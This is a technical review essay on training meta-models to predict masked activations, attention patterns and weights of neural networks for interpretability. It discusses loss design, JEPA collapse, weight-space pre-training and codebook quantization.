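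Subtracting the loss of a simple baseline in the same units fixes this. A normal distribution with the coordinate's overall mean and standard deviation can serve as the baseline. If the meta-model explains 75% of the variance and its errors are also normally distributed, the errors have half the coordinate's standard deviation. The meta-model's loss is then lower than the baseline's by log 2, or one bit, at any scale. The bits-per-spike scores in the mouse experiments subtract a baseline for a similar reason.

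A single normal distribution still has only one peak. For the example with u and v, it would be centred on (0.7, 0.3), with a wide spread to cover both answers. A mixture output does better by predicting several peaks and a weight for each:

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x),

where each N is a normal distribution with its own centre and spread. With two peaks, the meta-model can put 0.7 of the weight at u and 0.3 at v. Dinh and Vo suggest mixtures as one way to preserve several completions of a text, but they do not test them.

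Mixtures only partly solve the problem, because each plausible word can produce many different activations. A meta-model with ten peaks would still have to average within groups of words. With 100 peaks and an activation of 768 numbers, it would have to output 76,800 numbers for the centres alone. If a careless choice of mask lets the meta-model calculate the hidden activation exactly, it could also push the loss towards minus infinity by placing a peak on the answer and making it ever narrower. Setting a minimum width prevents this, but the best achievable loss then depends on the width the researcher chose. One alternative is to replace activations with entries from a codebook, so that the meta-model can use a softmax again. Another is to use a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by removing noise.

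### Letting the network choose its targets

Some of what makes an activation hard to predict may not be worth predicting. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network learns a representation of the hidden part and predicts that, instead of the original data. A context encoder f processes the visible part of the input, a target encoder f̄ processes the complete input, and a predictor g guesses the target encoder's output at the hidden position j. The loss is

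‖g(f(visible input), j) − f̄(complete input)ⱼ‖²,

averaged over inputs and hidden positions. This allows the target encoder to drop unpredictable details, such as a coin toss that affects only one cell of a grid.

If both encoders output the same constant vector for every input, the predictor can output that constant too and reach zero loss, even though the encoders keep no information about the input. This failure is called collapse. *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) describes the usual defence, which is to treat the two encoders differently. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss, but a stop-gradient prevents it from adjusting the target encoder directly. The target encoder's weights are instead a running average of the context encoder's. In Dinh and Vo's experiments, the target encoder keeps 99.6% of its old weights at each step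 and takes 0.4% from the context encoder, so it would need about 170 steps to move halfway to the context encoder's weights if those stayed fixed.

These measures make collapse less likely but do not rule it out, because the two encoders can still drift towards a constant output together. Contrastive methods add a penalty unless the representation of each input matches its partner better than it matches other inputs, which is impossible if all representations are the same. SIGReg, a more recent method, pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Dinh and Vo agree that this prevents collapse but argue that it cannot make the targets predictable. The overall spread is the sum of the spread between contexts and the spread within a context, and SIGReg controls only the sum. The representations could therefore have exactly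 the distribution SIGReg aims for and still be unrelated to the visible part of the input.

Two well-known systems, data2vec and I-JEPA, already predict activations from masked input. data2vec predicts a teacher network's internal representations of speech, images or text, and I-JEPA predicts a teacher's representations of hidden image regions. Both are meant to train a useful encoder, not to interpret a network. Their teacher is a slowly updated copy of the network in training rather than a finished network that someone wants to understand, and they mask the input, not the activations. Still, they show that predicting activations with a squared-error-style loss can work as a training signal.

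A meta-model that predicts a frozen network's activations directly has no collapse problem, because training can't change the targets. If it outputs a constant, its error equals the full variance of the activations, so the proportion of variance explained is zero. Collapse becomes possible if the targets come from an encoder trained to simplify the activations, because the encoder can learn to map every activation to the same vector.

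### Units without a fixed meaning

Even without collapse, the loss does not determine the coordinates of a learned representation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Social-JEPA* for a JEPA that has reached zero error. The error stays zero if we multiply the encoder's output by any invertible matrix A and change the predictor from g(z) to A g(A⁻¹z). The new predictor applies A⁻¹ to recover the original input, makes the old prediction, and multiplies it by A. The result matches the new target, which has also been multiplied by A.

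Suppose one unit of a meta-model tracks whether the text is in French and another tracks whether it is a question. Replacing the two units with their sum and difference preserves all the information and leaves the loss unchanged, but the new units no longer match the concepts. A linear probe would find both concepts equally well in either version. This weakens the hope that a researcher could identify concepts by looking at individual units, but it is less of a problem for the hope of needing fewer labels.

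The same argument works for any invertible function, not only linear maps, as long as the encoder and predictor are flexible enough to implement it. In practice the differences may be simpler. Zhang and colleagues found that JEPAs trained independently on different views of the same environment often had representations related by an approximately linear map. When the error isn't zero, the choice of A can change it. Rotations leave squared error unchanged, but shrinking every representation to a tenth of its size, which is a step towards collapse, reduces it a hundredfold.

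Frozen targets fix the coordinates of the meta-model's output but not those of its internal representation. If the next layer multiplies that representation by a weight matrix W, then applying any invertible matrix A to the representation and replacing W with WA⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Another constraint is needed to single out particular units, such as a sparsity penalty or a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately.

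### The JEPA paradox in text

JEPAs work well for images, video and audio, but they have not become a standard way to train text encoders. Dinh and Vo argue that the reason is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible representations of the hidden part given the visible part. The visible part of a photograph usually determines a missing patch except for details of texture, so this average is close to all the possible representations. The possible completions of a sentence may have representations that point in quite different directions and have no meaningful average. The predictor then has a large error that it cannot remove while the target encoder keeps these representations apart. The encoder can reduce the error by merging them, but this loses information, so on this account ambiguity pushes the network towards collapse.

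To test this, Dinh and Vo trained an image model following I-JEPA on 100,000 images and a text version, T-JEPA, on 100,000 English sentences. T-JEPA hid one to five spans of up to five tokens in each sentence. In the main run, its training became unstable at step 9,340. The effective rank of its representations on held-out sentences, roughly the number of directions they vary in, eventually fell from 4.66 to 1.57. By then, the representations of different sentences pointed in almost the same direction.

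Dinh and Vo also trained T-JEPA and several other methods on 3 million sentences, froze the encoders and tested them on labelled tasks. Barlow Twins and BYOL both learn by matching two altered versions of the same sentence, but Barlow Twins also explicitly penalizes redundant dimensions. Dinh and Vo altered the sentences either by masking words or by replacing them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

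| Method | Film review sentiment (chance: 50) | Relation between two sentences (chance: 33) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| Barlow Twins, masked words | 64.3 | 45.6 |
| Barlow Twins, replaced words | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| BYOL, masked words | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| T-JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 |

T-JEPA performs at chance, but it is less certain that ambiguity was the cause. Dinh and Vo cite BYOL as evidence, since it fails with masked words but not with replaced ones, where most of the sentence stays intact. But Barlow Twins does slightly better with masked words than with replaced ones. Masking seems to hurt mainly methods with no explicit protection against collapse, which suggests that better protection might have prevented part of T-JEPA's failure. The comparison also leaves out data2vec, although its developers had evaluated it on text.

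The internal measurements are weaker evidence than the accuracies. The image model, the healthy comparison, ended with an effective rank of only about 4.8 out of a possible 1,280, hardly more than T-JEPA had before it failed. Dinh and Vo also claim that T-JEPA's targets were hard to predict before its representations collapsed, as expected if ambiguity caused the collapse. The main run fits this order, but in five further runs the representations pointed in nearly the same direction from early on, so we can't tell from those runs which came first.

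Another problem with their direct measurement of ambiguity is that it varied text and images in different ways. For text, they sampled 16 plausible completions of each gap from a masked language model and measured how far apart the resulting target representations were. For images, they added small amounts of noise to the same picture 16 times. At step 9,340, the variance was about twice as high for text (0.0116 versus 0.0059 on held-out data). But different completions of a sentence should vary more than noisy copies of one picture, even if text is not inherently more ambiguous than images. The two encoders may also represent their inputs at different scales, in which case their variances are not comparable.

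Systems that add a JEPA loss to ordinary next-token training have done better. On a task of writing regular expressions from descriptions, Dinh and Vo report that LLM-JEPA reached 70.4% accuracy with both losses, 57.3% with the next-token loss alone and 0% with the JEPA loss alone. The JEPA loss alone doesn't train the model to write an answer, so the 0% is weak evidence about the quality of the representations. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) found that LLM-JEPA still made mistakes on examples where the representations of the question and the answer were almost perfectly aligned. Their own method got more answers right with slightly worse alignment. A low error in predicting representations therefore doesn't guarantee that the representations contain what a task needs.

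### How much of this applies to a frozen network?

T-JEPA's collapse does not occur with frozen activations, but the hidden activations can still be ambiguous, depending on the mask. If a researcher hides a whole column of the grid, squared error favours the conditional mean, which is an average of the activations that each plausible word would produce. If part of the column stays visible, it usually identifies the word, which leaves much less ambiguity. When the visible activations fully determine the hidden ones, the conditional mean is the correct answer.

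The amount of ambiguity may also differ between layers. In the lowest layers of a left-to-right model, the vectors for "hairy" and "asleep" mostly reflect the words themselves and could be far apart. In higher layers, each vector helps predict the next token, which may well be a full stop in both cases, so the two vectors could be closer together.

Researchers can measure this before training a meta-model. Dinh and Vo's procedure for text needs little change to work on a frozen language model. Researchers hide a word, sample replacements from the target network's predictions, run the target network on each one, and compute the variance of the activations at the hidden position. If the meta-model receives only the words to the left, this variance estimates the error it can't remove. The estimate is most accurate for text that the target network generated, since its predictions are then the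 true probabilities. If the result is 10% of the total variance at that layer, training with squared error will give predictions close to real activations. If it is 80%, most predictions will be averages of incompatible alternatives, and a codebook or a mixture is probably worth the extra work.

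## Has masked prediction been tried on the inside of a network?

Researchers have trained masked models on neural networks' attention patterns and on their weights. Searches have found no published interpretability study that masks a language model's activation vectors and trains a second network to predict them.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) masks random tokens in the text, runs the target network on what is left, and trains an SAE on the resulting activations with the usual loss. Despite the paper's title, this is not masked prediction of activations, because the SAE is given the whole of each activation it reconstructs and never has to predict anything missing. The masking is meant to vary the contexts in which words occur, which breaks up features that usually appear together.

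### Filling in attention patterns

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. For a text of 256 tokens, they form a 256-by-256 grid, which is empty above the diagonal because a left-to-right model has no access to later tokens. Researchers call this grid an attention pattern.

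In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated these patterns as greyscale images. They recorded the patterns while running StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, on Java files. The smallest version has 3 billion parameters and 720 heads, and the largest has 15 billion parameters and 1,920 heads. They divided each pattern into patches of 32 by 32 numbers, hid half of the patches and trained a transformer called AP-MAE to fill them in. Only 36 patches lie on or below the diagonal, so AP-MAE predicts about 18 patches from the other 18. It trained on 72 million patterns in less than 100 GPU-hours.

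This is close to the original proposal because attention patterns, like activations, depend on the input. But a pattern only records where a head takes information from, not the information itself, which is in the activations.

In Katzy and colleagues' work, a few numbers dominated the loss because a few tokens usually receive most of a head's attention. When they trained on the raw patterns, the filled-in patches were corrupted. They solved this by first taking the natural logarithm of the patterns. Attention shares of 0.9 and 0.0009 differ by a factor of 1,000, but their logarithms are −0.1 and −7.0, so errors on small shares also count. Activations would need a different transformation, because many are negative and have no logarithm.

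Some of the hidden patches may be easy to fill in. If every later position attends to the same token, the pattern contains a vertical stripe, and AP-MAE can continue the stripe from a visible patch into a hidden one. Katzy and colleagues left comparisons with simpler methods to future work, so it isn't clear how much of the low loss comes from extending such stripes.

Unlike activations, attention patterns have the same format in every model, so Katzy and colleagues could test each AP-MAE on models it had not been trained on. An AP-MAE trained on the 3-billion-parameter model had a 9% higher loss on the 7-billion model than an AP-MAE trained on the 7-billion model itself. When either the training or the test patterns came from the 15-billion model, the loss was 22% to 40% higher. The researchers call this minimal degradation, which seems generous for the larger differences.

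### What the attention model was good for

To see what AP-MAE had learned, Katzy and colleagues grouped similar patterns using the vector it produces to summarize each one, separately for each head. The inputs came from ten kinds of code completion, such as filling in a variable name or a closing bracket, plus one set of random tokens. Some groups matched patterns that earlier researchers had described, including vertical stripes at rare words. Others contained square blocks that Katzy and colleagues had not seen documented before, and these blocks disappeared when the input was random. Similar blocks of different sizes ended up in different groups. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the masked objective, which they say leads a model to represent an image as a whole instead of as a combination of parts. This is a drawback if the goal is to separate an activation into concepts.

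They then tried to predict whether StarCoder2's completion was correct from the group that each head's pattern belonged to. A decision-tree classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, on data where half the completions were correct. It did best on line endings and reached only 55% to 60% on variable names and text strings. They did not compare this with the probability StarCoder2 gave its own completion, which takes no extra computation to record and may predict errors just as well. They also did not train the same encoder with a different objective, so we can't tell whether the result is due to masking.

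Their last experiment did change the target network. They switched off the heads that most influenced the classifier and tested StarCoder2 on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. For line endings in the largest model, switching off a few of these heads corrected up to 271 more completions than it spoiled, a net gain of 13.6% of the 2,000. For text strings, the best net gain was 112 completions. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more good answers to spoil.

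Switching off more of these heads made accuracy collapse, at between 100 and 400 heads in the cases reported in detail, whereas switching off random heads reduced it gradually. The classifier had therefore found heads that matter to StarCoder2. But switching off a head removes everything it does, so the experiment doesn't show that the patterns AP-MAE had grouped caused the collapse. Katzy and colleagues present the method as an efficient way to find heads worth studying, not as an explanation of what those heads do.

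### Masking weights instead of activations

*Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability* (Dordevic, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, has an aim closer to the proposal's, though its data is less similar. Labels for interpretability are hard to obtain, so Dordevic asked whether a meta-model could learn from unlabelled networks first. She masked weights, which stay fixed after training and don't depend on the input, so each training example was a complete network.

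She had no interpretability labels either, so she tested the meta-model on facts about how each network had been trained. She reasoned that a meta-model that failed on these would probably fail on anything harder.

She used two collections of small networks that classify handwritten digits. She trained the first, the missing-digit collection, herself. It has 7,477 networks with 2,043 weights each, and each network learned from only nine of the ten digits. The second is a published collection of networks with varied settings and 2,464 weights each.

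The networks in this varied collection differ in their random starting weights and in training settings such as the learning rate.

Dordevic cut each layer's weights into chunks of eight numbers, which gives about 260 chunks for a network in the missing-digit collection. She hid each chunk with probability 0.2, or about 50 chunks at a time, by replacing its numbers with zeros and setting an extra number to 1 to mark it as hidden. A transformer encoder then took in all the chunks together and predicted the eight numbers in each hidden one.

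The loss was squared error on the hidden chunks, divided by the variance of the layer they came from:

loss = (1/C) Σₗ (squared error on hidden weights in layer l) / σₗ².

Here σₗ² is the average variance of the weights in layer l, and C keeps the loss on its original scale. This layer-wise normalization is a coarser version of standardizing each coordinate. It stops layers with large weights from dominating the loss, but it does not balance the weights within a layer.

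### Reordering neurons

Weights have a complication that the activations of a single frozen network do not. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. For a layer with input x, this means that

W₂ s(W₁x + b) = W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x + Pb),

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the hidden neurons, b is a vector of constants, s is the function applied to each neuron, and P is any reordering. The P inside s changes the order of the neurons, and Pᵀ changes it back. The networks in the missing-digit collection have hidden layers of 8, 6, 4 and 20 units, so each can be written in 8! × 6! × 4! × 20! ways, or about 1.7 × 10²⁷.

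Dordevic therefore reordered the neurons at random in every pass through the data, so the meta-model almost never received the same list of weights twice. Without reordering, the meta-model improved on the training networks but not on new ones, though she had searched less thoroughly for good settings in that case. When she trained on labels directly, 5,000 different networks gave better results than 500 networks with ten reordered versions of each.

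*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* reports a similar benefit from reordering for a meta-model trained only on labels. The meta-model had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of image a classifier had learned to recognize. The correct answer was among its top ten guesses 47% of the time without reordering and 86% of the time with it.

### A long plateau and a sudden drop

For about 80 passes through the missing-digit collection, Dordevic's meta-model guessed values close to the average weight, which is the best guess under squared error for a model that ignores the context. Then the loss fell suddenly, and the guesses began to follow the differences between networks. The same thing happened on the varied collection, after about 170 passes in one set of runs. She searched extensively but found no settings that gave equally good results without such a drop. A researcher who tries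 this on activations and gets only averages at first should probably keep training for a while before giving up.

On test networks, the meta-model eventually explained 53% of the variance of the hidden weights in the missing-digit collection (R² = 0.53) but only 13% in the varied one. Dordevic suggests that the varied networks are harder because their settings differ more and because some had hardly learned anything. The varied networks classified 79% of digits correctly on average, but a noticeable number scored barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

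It's hard to judge whether these scores are good. Training depends on random starting weights, so the visible chunks probably don't determine the hidden ones, in which case no predictor could reach 100%. She also stopped the runs after 24 and 48 hours, while the loss was still falling.

The repair test is more informative. Dordevic replaced the masked weights with the meta-model's guesses and measured how well the networks still classified digits. In the missing-digit collection, average accuracy was 94% before masking and 68.4% after the repair; random guessing among the nine digits would give 11%. Filling the gaps with zeros, average weights or two kinds of random numbers gave much lower accuracy. Before the drop in the meta-model's loss, its repairs worked about as well as filling the gaps with average weights.

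This test measures whether the errors affect the network's output. Squared error does not, because two predictions with the same squared error can change the output by very different amounts. The equivalent test for activations would be to insert the predicted vector into the target network, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output changes.

### Did it help with other tasks?

Dordevic adapted the pre-trained meta-model to a labelled task by replacing its last block and output layer with new ones and training the whole model on the labels. She compared this with a meta-model that started from random weights. In one version, the labelled set included the networks used for pre-training, so pre-training added no new networks. In the other, the training set had only 500 labelled networks, none of them used in pre-training.

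Two of the tasks are to identify the missing digit. In the easier version, each network's nine outputs are always in numerical order, so each output can represent only one of two digits, and the meta-model only has to find where the sequence skips a digit. In the harder version, the outputs are in random order. The remaining tasks use the varied collection. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on new images and on its training images.

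| Task (measure) | All labels, from scratch | All labels, pre-trained | 500 labels, from scratch | 500 labels, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing digit, outputs in order (accuracy) | 93.8% | 84.5% | 63.5% | 45.8% |
| Missing digit, outputs shuffled (accuracy) | 37.8% | 40.0% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| Network's test accuracy (R²) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Generalization gap (R²) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
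| Length of training (R²) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Activation function (accuracy) | 82.8% | 83.7% | 73.0% | 78.1% |
| Initialization method (accuracy) | 63.2% | 72.2% | 65.6% | 62.9% |

The gains were clearest with 500 labels, on the generalization gap and the harder missing-digit task. With all the labels, most gains were small, and those on test accuracy and the generalization gap shrank as training went on. BERT's gains were also largest when labels were scarce.

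Differences of two or three points mean little. When trained from scratch, the meta-model identified the initialization method less often with 6,500 labelled networks than with 500, which suggests that noise or poor settings can shift a score by that much. The varied collection also includes several snapshots from each training run, so its test networks are not all independent.

### Regularization or understanding?

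Dordevic thinks pre-training works partly as regularization, which is anything that stops a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. Pre-training helped on the harder missing-digit task and on the activation function, where the meta-model trained from scratch had overfitted. She had already tried stronger conventional regularization on these tasks without improving the results, so pre-training must have contributed something those methods did not.

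The easier missing-digit task fits this explanation less well. With 500 labels, training from scratch overfitted there too, but pre-training lowered accuracy by 18 points. Dordevic suspects that the pre-trained meta-model relied less on the telltale order of the outputs. Or the training settings may have been wrong for it, since she chose them for meta-models that started from scratch and did not adjust them after pre-training. This puts pre-training at a disadvantage in every comparison, so its losses may be overstated and its gains understated.

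The reconstruction score did not reliably predict whether pre-training would be useful. Pre-training helped on most tasks in the varied collection, where the reconstruction explained only 13% of the variance, but had mixed results where the reconstruction explained 53%. As in the mouse experiments, a researcher would have to test each use separately.

It is also unclear how much any of these tasks requires understanding what a network does. Dordevic cites earlier work in which simple statistics of a network's weights predicted its accuracy with an R² above 0.98. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* tests for this kind of shortcut by shuffling neurons without moving the corresponding weights in the next layer. This breaks the classifier but barely changes the overall statistics of its weights. After one layer was shuffled, the meta-model got worse at identifying the kind of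 image but stayed far above chance, so it relied partly on statistics that have little to do with the network's behaviour. Dordevic did not run this test, which would be a useful check on her results.

The harder missing-digit task is the closest to interpretability, because solving it seems to require some idea of which shapes a network can detect. The best accuracy on this task was 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. It is unclear whether the method would work on larger networks. Dordevic's networks had about 2,000 weights each, all networks in a collection shared one design, and none was a language model.

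### How much to hide

Dordevic also tried different masking rates on the varied collection. At higher rates, the loss dropped earlier and was lower per hidden chunk, which is surprising because the meta-model had less context to predict from. She suggests that heavier masking forces it to learn more robust patterns. A simpler explanation is that it learns only from hidden chunks, so hiding more of them gives it more to learn from in each pass. Because the runs had not converged, the losses can't show whether the meta-model learned better or only faster. She did not check whether higher rates helped on labelled tasks.

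Masking itself can give an advantage over PCA, even when both methods are linear. In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) studied a linear model trained on data whose coordinates share a hidden quantity but have different amounts of noise. They prove that masked prediction can recover the shared quantity in cases where ordinary reconstruction, which is equivalent to PCA, fails with a comparable amount of data. Intuitively, a very noisy coordinate dominates PCA because of its large variance, but representing that noise doesn't improve masked prediction, since the noise can't be predicted from the other coordinates. Standardizing the coordinates first might remove some of the advantage.

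Medina Moreira and colleagues distinguish this advantage from a second one: drawing new masks for each example, instead of reusing a fixed set, reduces the amount of data needed in some cases. They found that random cropping and flipping can hide the second advantage in image training, because they also change the prediction task each time. Reordering neurons has much the same effect for weights. Activations from a frozen network have no equivalent reordering, so drawing new masks may matter more for them.

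### Later work on weights

Weight-space research has also moved towards rebuilding whole networks from compressed versions. In *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024) trained an autoencoder, SANE, to compress short stretches of a network's weights and rebuild them. A contrastive loss also trains it to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same network. An earlier method from the same line of research used masking as one way to create such versions, but SANE uses only noise and reordering.

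SANE keeps modified versions of two precautions in Dordevic's method. It standardizes each layer's weights before training, and it handles reordering by first matching every network's neurons to those of a reference network. Because it processes a network in pieces, it can handle image classifiers with 12 million weights, thousands of times more than Dordevic's networks have.

At that size, SANE's representations were about as good as the baselines for predicting a network's properties, such as its accuracy. The improvements were larger when SANE was used to generate new weights. Networks that started from those weights beat the baselines by 31% on the original task and by 28% after further training on a new one. This is useful for training networks, but it gives little support to the idea that unlabelled pre-training will make networks easier to understand.

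Weights do have one advantage over activations for interpretability, since they contain even behaviour that only a very rare input would trigger. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* points out that probes and SAEs can miss such behaviour because they depend on the inputs a researcher happens to use. The essay also notes that the meta-model in every earlier paper was larger than the networks it studied. The essay's own meta-model had 400 million parameters and took about 400,000 weights from each classifier as input. At that ratio, a meta-model for a language model with a billion weights would need a trillion parameters.

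## Can activations be converted into a fixed vocabulary?

If researchers replaced activations with symbols from a fixed list, a meta-model could assign each candidate symbol a probability, as BERT does with words, instead of predicting an average. Text comes with such a list, but researchers have to make one for activations, and converting activations into its symbols always discards some information. They can divide each coordinate's range into bins, match each whole vector to an entry in a codebook, or treat the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as symbols.

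### One letter per number

Binning replaces each number with a label for the range it falls in. If "low" covers 0 to 1 and "medium" covers 1 to 2, then 1.99 gets the same label as 1.01 but not 2.01. A softmax over the labels also ignores their order. When the correct label is "high", the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on "medium" or on "zero".

Puglisi and colleagues used bins to turn a small digit classifier's activations into text for a language model. The classifier's first layer applies eight filters to an image, each producing a 14-by-14 map, for a total of 1,568 numbers. They replaced each number with one of five letters, standing for zero, low, medium, high and very high, and chose the thresholds separately for each filter. Each letter carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, so all the letters together carry at most 3,641 bits, compared with 50,176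 in the original 32-bit numbers. Converting a zero, the most common value, loses no information, because the layer's outputs are never negative.

They then trained two language models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, on sequences that contained a prompt, the letters and a description of the shapes in the image. The loss was

−log p(prompt) − Σᵢ log p(letters of map i | prompt, earlier maps) − log p(description | prompt, all letters).

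On new synthetic images, both models identified the shapes with 80% accuracy from the letters alone. Real digits have no definitive list of shapes, so Puglisi and colleagues judged those answers themselves. Mistral gave sensible answers for 12 of 20 digits, and Mixtral gave a shape count and a description for 18 of 20. These figures are only a rough guide. Mistral listed as many as 14 shapes for some digits, but never more than four for a synthetic image.

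After training, Mixtral could continue a short string of letters, and Puglisi and colleagues could not tell the patterns it produced from real ones, so it had learned something about the structure of the activations. But every run included the letter-prediction term, so it is unclear whether this knowledge improved the descriptions. The first layer is also probably the easiest to describe, because its maps are filtered copies of the image. A model could recognize a diagonal in them much as it would in the pixels.

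The model predicts the letters from left to right, so this isn't masked prediction. A masked model that predicts the letters for two coordinates at once gives separate probabilities for each letter. Like an average, these don't show which values occur together. A left-to-right model predicts the second letter using the first, so it can learn which combinations occur. A masked model can learn this too if the mask sometimes leaves one of the two coordinates visible.

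Binning also produces very long sequences. The four words of "my dog is hairy" would become 36,864 letters in the smaller version of BERT.

### One symbol per vector

With a codebook, the same four words would become 48 symbols, one for each vector in the grid. The simplest way to build a codebook is k-means clustering. A researcher picks some starting vectors, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each vector to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the vectors barely move. The final vectors are the codebook's entries.

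Another way is to train an autoencoder whose code has to be a codebook entry. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, did this with activations from frozen language models. An encoder turns an activation h into a vector z, the nearest entry e takes the place of z, and a decoder turns e into a reconstruction ĥ. The loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖².

The first term measures how good the reconstruction is, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the entries. Choosing the nearest entry is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training computes the encoder's gradient as if that step weren't there. Each entry is set to a running average of the vectors assigned to it.

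A choice from 8,192 entries carries at most 13 bits, because 2¹³ = 8,192. An activation with 2,048 coordinates takes up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per coordinate. This comparison exaggerates how much information is lost, because the text determines the activation, and four tokens from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 can be specified in about 60 bits. But even one of those tokens takes about 15 bits, so a codebook of this size can't give every token its own entry, let alone every token in every context.

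### Speech, images and brain recordings

Codebooks have nevertheless worked well as targets for other continuous data. Speech has no ready-made list of sound units, so Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) made one in *HuBERT* by sorting acoustic measurements into 100 clusters with k-means. They hid spans of audio and trained a transformer to predict which cluster each hidden 20-millisecond frame belonged to. For a second round of training, they sorted the first model's sixth-layer activations into 500 clusters and used those as targets. The resulting models matched or beat the best earlier method, wav2vec 2.0, on speech recognition.

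The second round is close to masked prediction of a frozen network's activations, because its targets are clusters of activations from a model that has finished training. But the visible input is still audio, and the aim was to recognize speech. Hsu and colleagues think the clusters mainly have to be consistent and don't have to be very good. They computed the loss only on hidden frames, since a model trained on visible frames would just learn to imitate the clustering.

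Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to images in *BEiT*. They divided each image into 196 patches, used an existing codebook of 8,192 entries to convert the image into 196 symbols, hid about 40% of the patches and trained a transformer to predict the missing symbols. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers, the same as an activation in the smaller BERT model. Bao and colleagues argue that predicting pixels wastes a model's capacity on fine detail, and report that predicting symbols worked much better in their own comparison.

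*mc-BEiT* (2022) describes BEiT's task as single-choice classification. Even when a patch lies almost halfway between two vocabulary entries, only one counts as correct, so the loss penalizes a reasonable guess of the other. *Teaching Matters* (2022) contrasts BEiT with MAE, a masked image model that reconstructs pixels directly instead of predicting codes.

HuBERT and BEiT both use codes only for the targets and keep the visible input continuous. This would make sense for activations too, because the codebook would reduce the detail the meta-model has to predict, but the meta-model could still use everything in the visible vectors.

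Brain recordings are an example with less data. In *Du-IN*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded 12 patients with electrodes in their brains as they read 61 Chinese words aloud, 50 times each. For each patient, the researchers trained a codebook to reconstruct the signals, hid about half of the 100-millisecond segments and trained a transformer to predict the missing codes. After further training on labelled recordings, the transformer identified the word being spoken 62.7% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the same design without pre-training and 1.6% for random guessing. Accuracy was 58.2% when this training started from the codebook's encoder, without the masked stage, so masked prediction seems to account for most of the improvement.

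Some of the improvement came from pre-training on the task recordings, without their labels. When Zheng and colleagues left those recordings out, accuracy was 60.0%. Another variant reached only 44.2%. Judging by its name, it passes the quantized vectors to the word classifier. If so, the codes were useful as targets but had lost information that the classifier needed. None of these comparisons shows whether predicting the signal itself with squared error would have worked as well.

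### Codebooks for language models

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the output of each attention head or MLP in a language model with the sum of the k codebook entries most similar to it. They then trained the whole network further so that it could work with these restricted outputs. Using several entries at once allows more detail. Identifying one entry in a codebook of 10,000 takes 14 bits, while identifying a set of eight takes 91 and a set of 100 takes 804.

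The codes seem to represent real parts of the network's computation. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to predict sequences from a system with 100 possible states. Its activations had only 128 numbers, but individual codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions changed almost entirely to those for the new state.

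However, this worked because they had adapted the network to its codebooks. A 24-layer language model predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and about 46% after training with codebooks on its attention heads. When they froze the model and trained the codebooks only to reconstruct its activations, accuracy fell to 28.4%. They did not tune every setting for this comparison. Errors can also add up across 24 layers, so replacing a single layer would probably do less damage. Still, someone who wants to understand a particular network has to choose between codes that lose much of the information it uses and codes that describe a modified version of it.

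Yu and colleagues used a codebook of 400 entries to group last-layer activations from texts such as news articles and film reviews. They kept the network frozen and did not put the codes back into it. To check whether a group was relevant to the model's classification, they removed the direction of the group's average vector from the activation and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Their method had the largest effect in six of the nine comparisons they highlight, but plain k-means was often close. On news articles, for example, the change with RoBERTa was 0.726 for the codebook and 0.718 for k-means, and with Qwen it was 0.195 and 0.203. The codebook had a clearer advantage with Llama, but k-means still seems good enough for a first experiment.

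Neither project trained a model to predict masked codes. Yu and colleagues' method would need little change to do this, since it already gives each token a code. But success at this task would not make the codes meaningful. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested codebooks in agents that learn a model of their environment. The codes were inconsistent and not necessarily unique, and they did little to separate concepts. Such codes might still work as training targets, since HuBERT did well with rough clusters, but researchers should look for concepts in the meta-model's representation rather than assume each code is one.

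### Unused entries

A codebook can end up using only a small fraction of its entries, because the others are never the nearest one to any activation. An entry that starts far from the data gets no assignments, so nothing moves it closer. In the state-prediction network of Tamkin and colleagues, each codebook had 10,000 entries, but the four MLP codebooks used only 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of them. Zheng and colleagues also report that very large codebooks often collapsed, and suspect that there was too little data to support codebooks of that size.

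Unused entries don't always indicate a failure. The sequences in the state-prediction task consist of digits, so 11 codes may be enough for the first MLP. Tamkin and colleagues also got lower accuracy when they started with fewer entries, even though most of the extra ones went unused.

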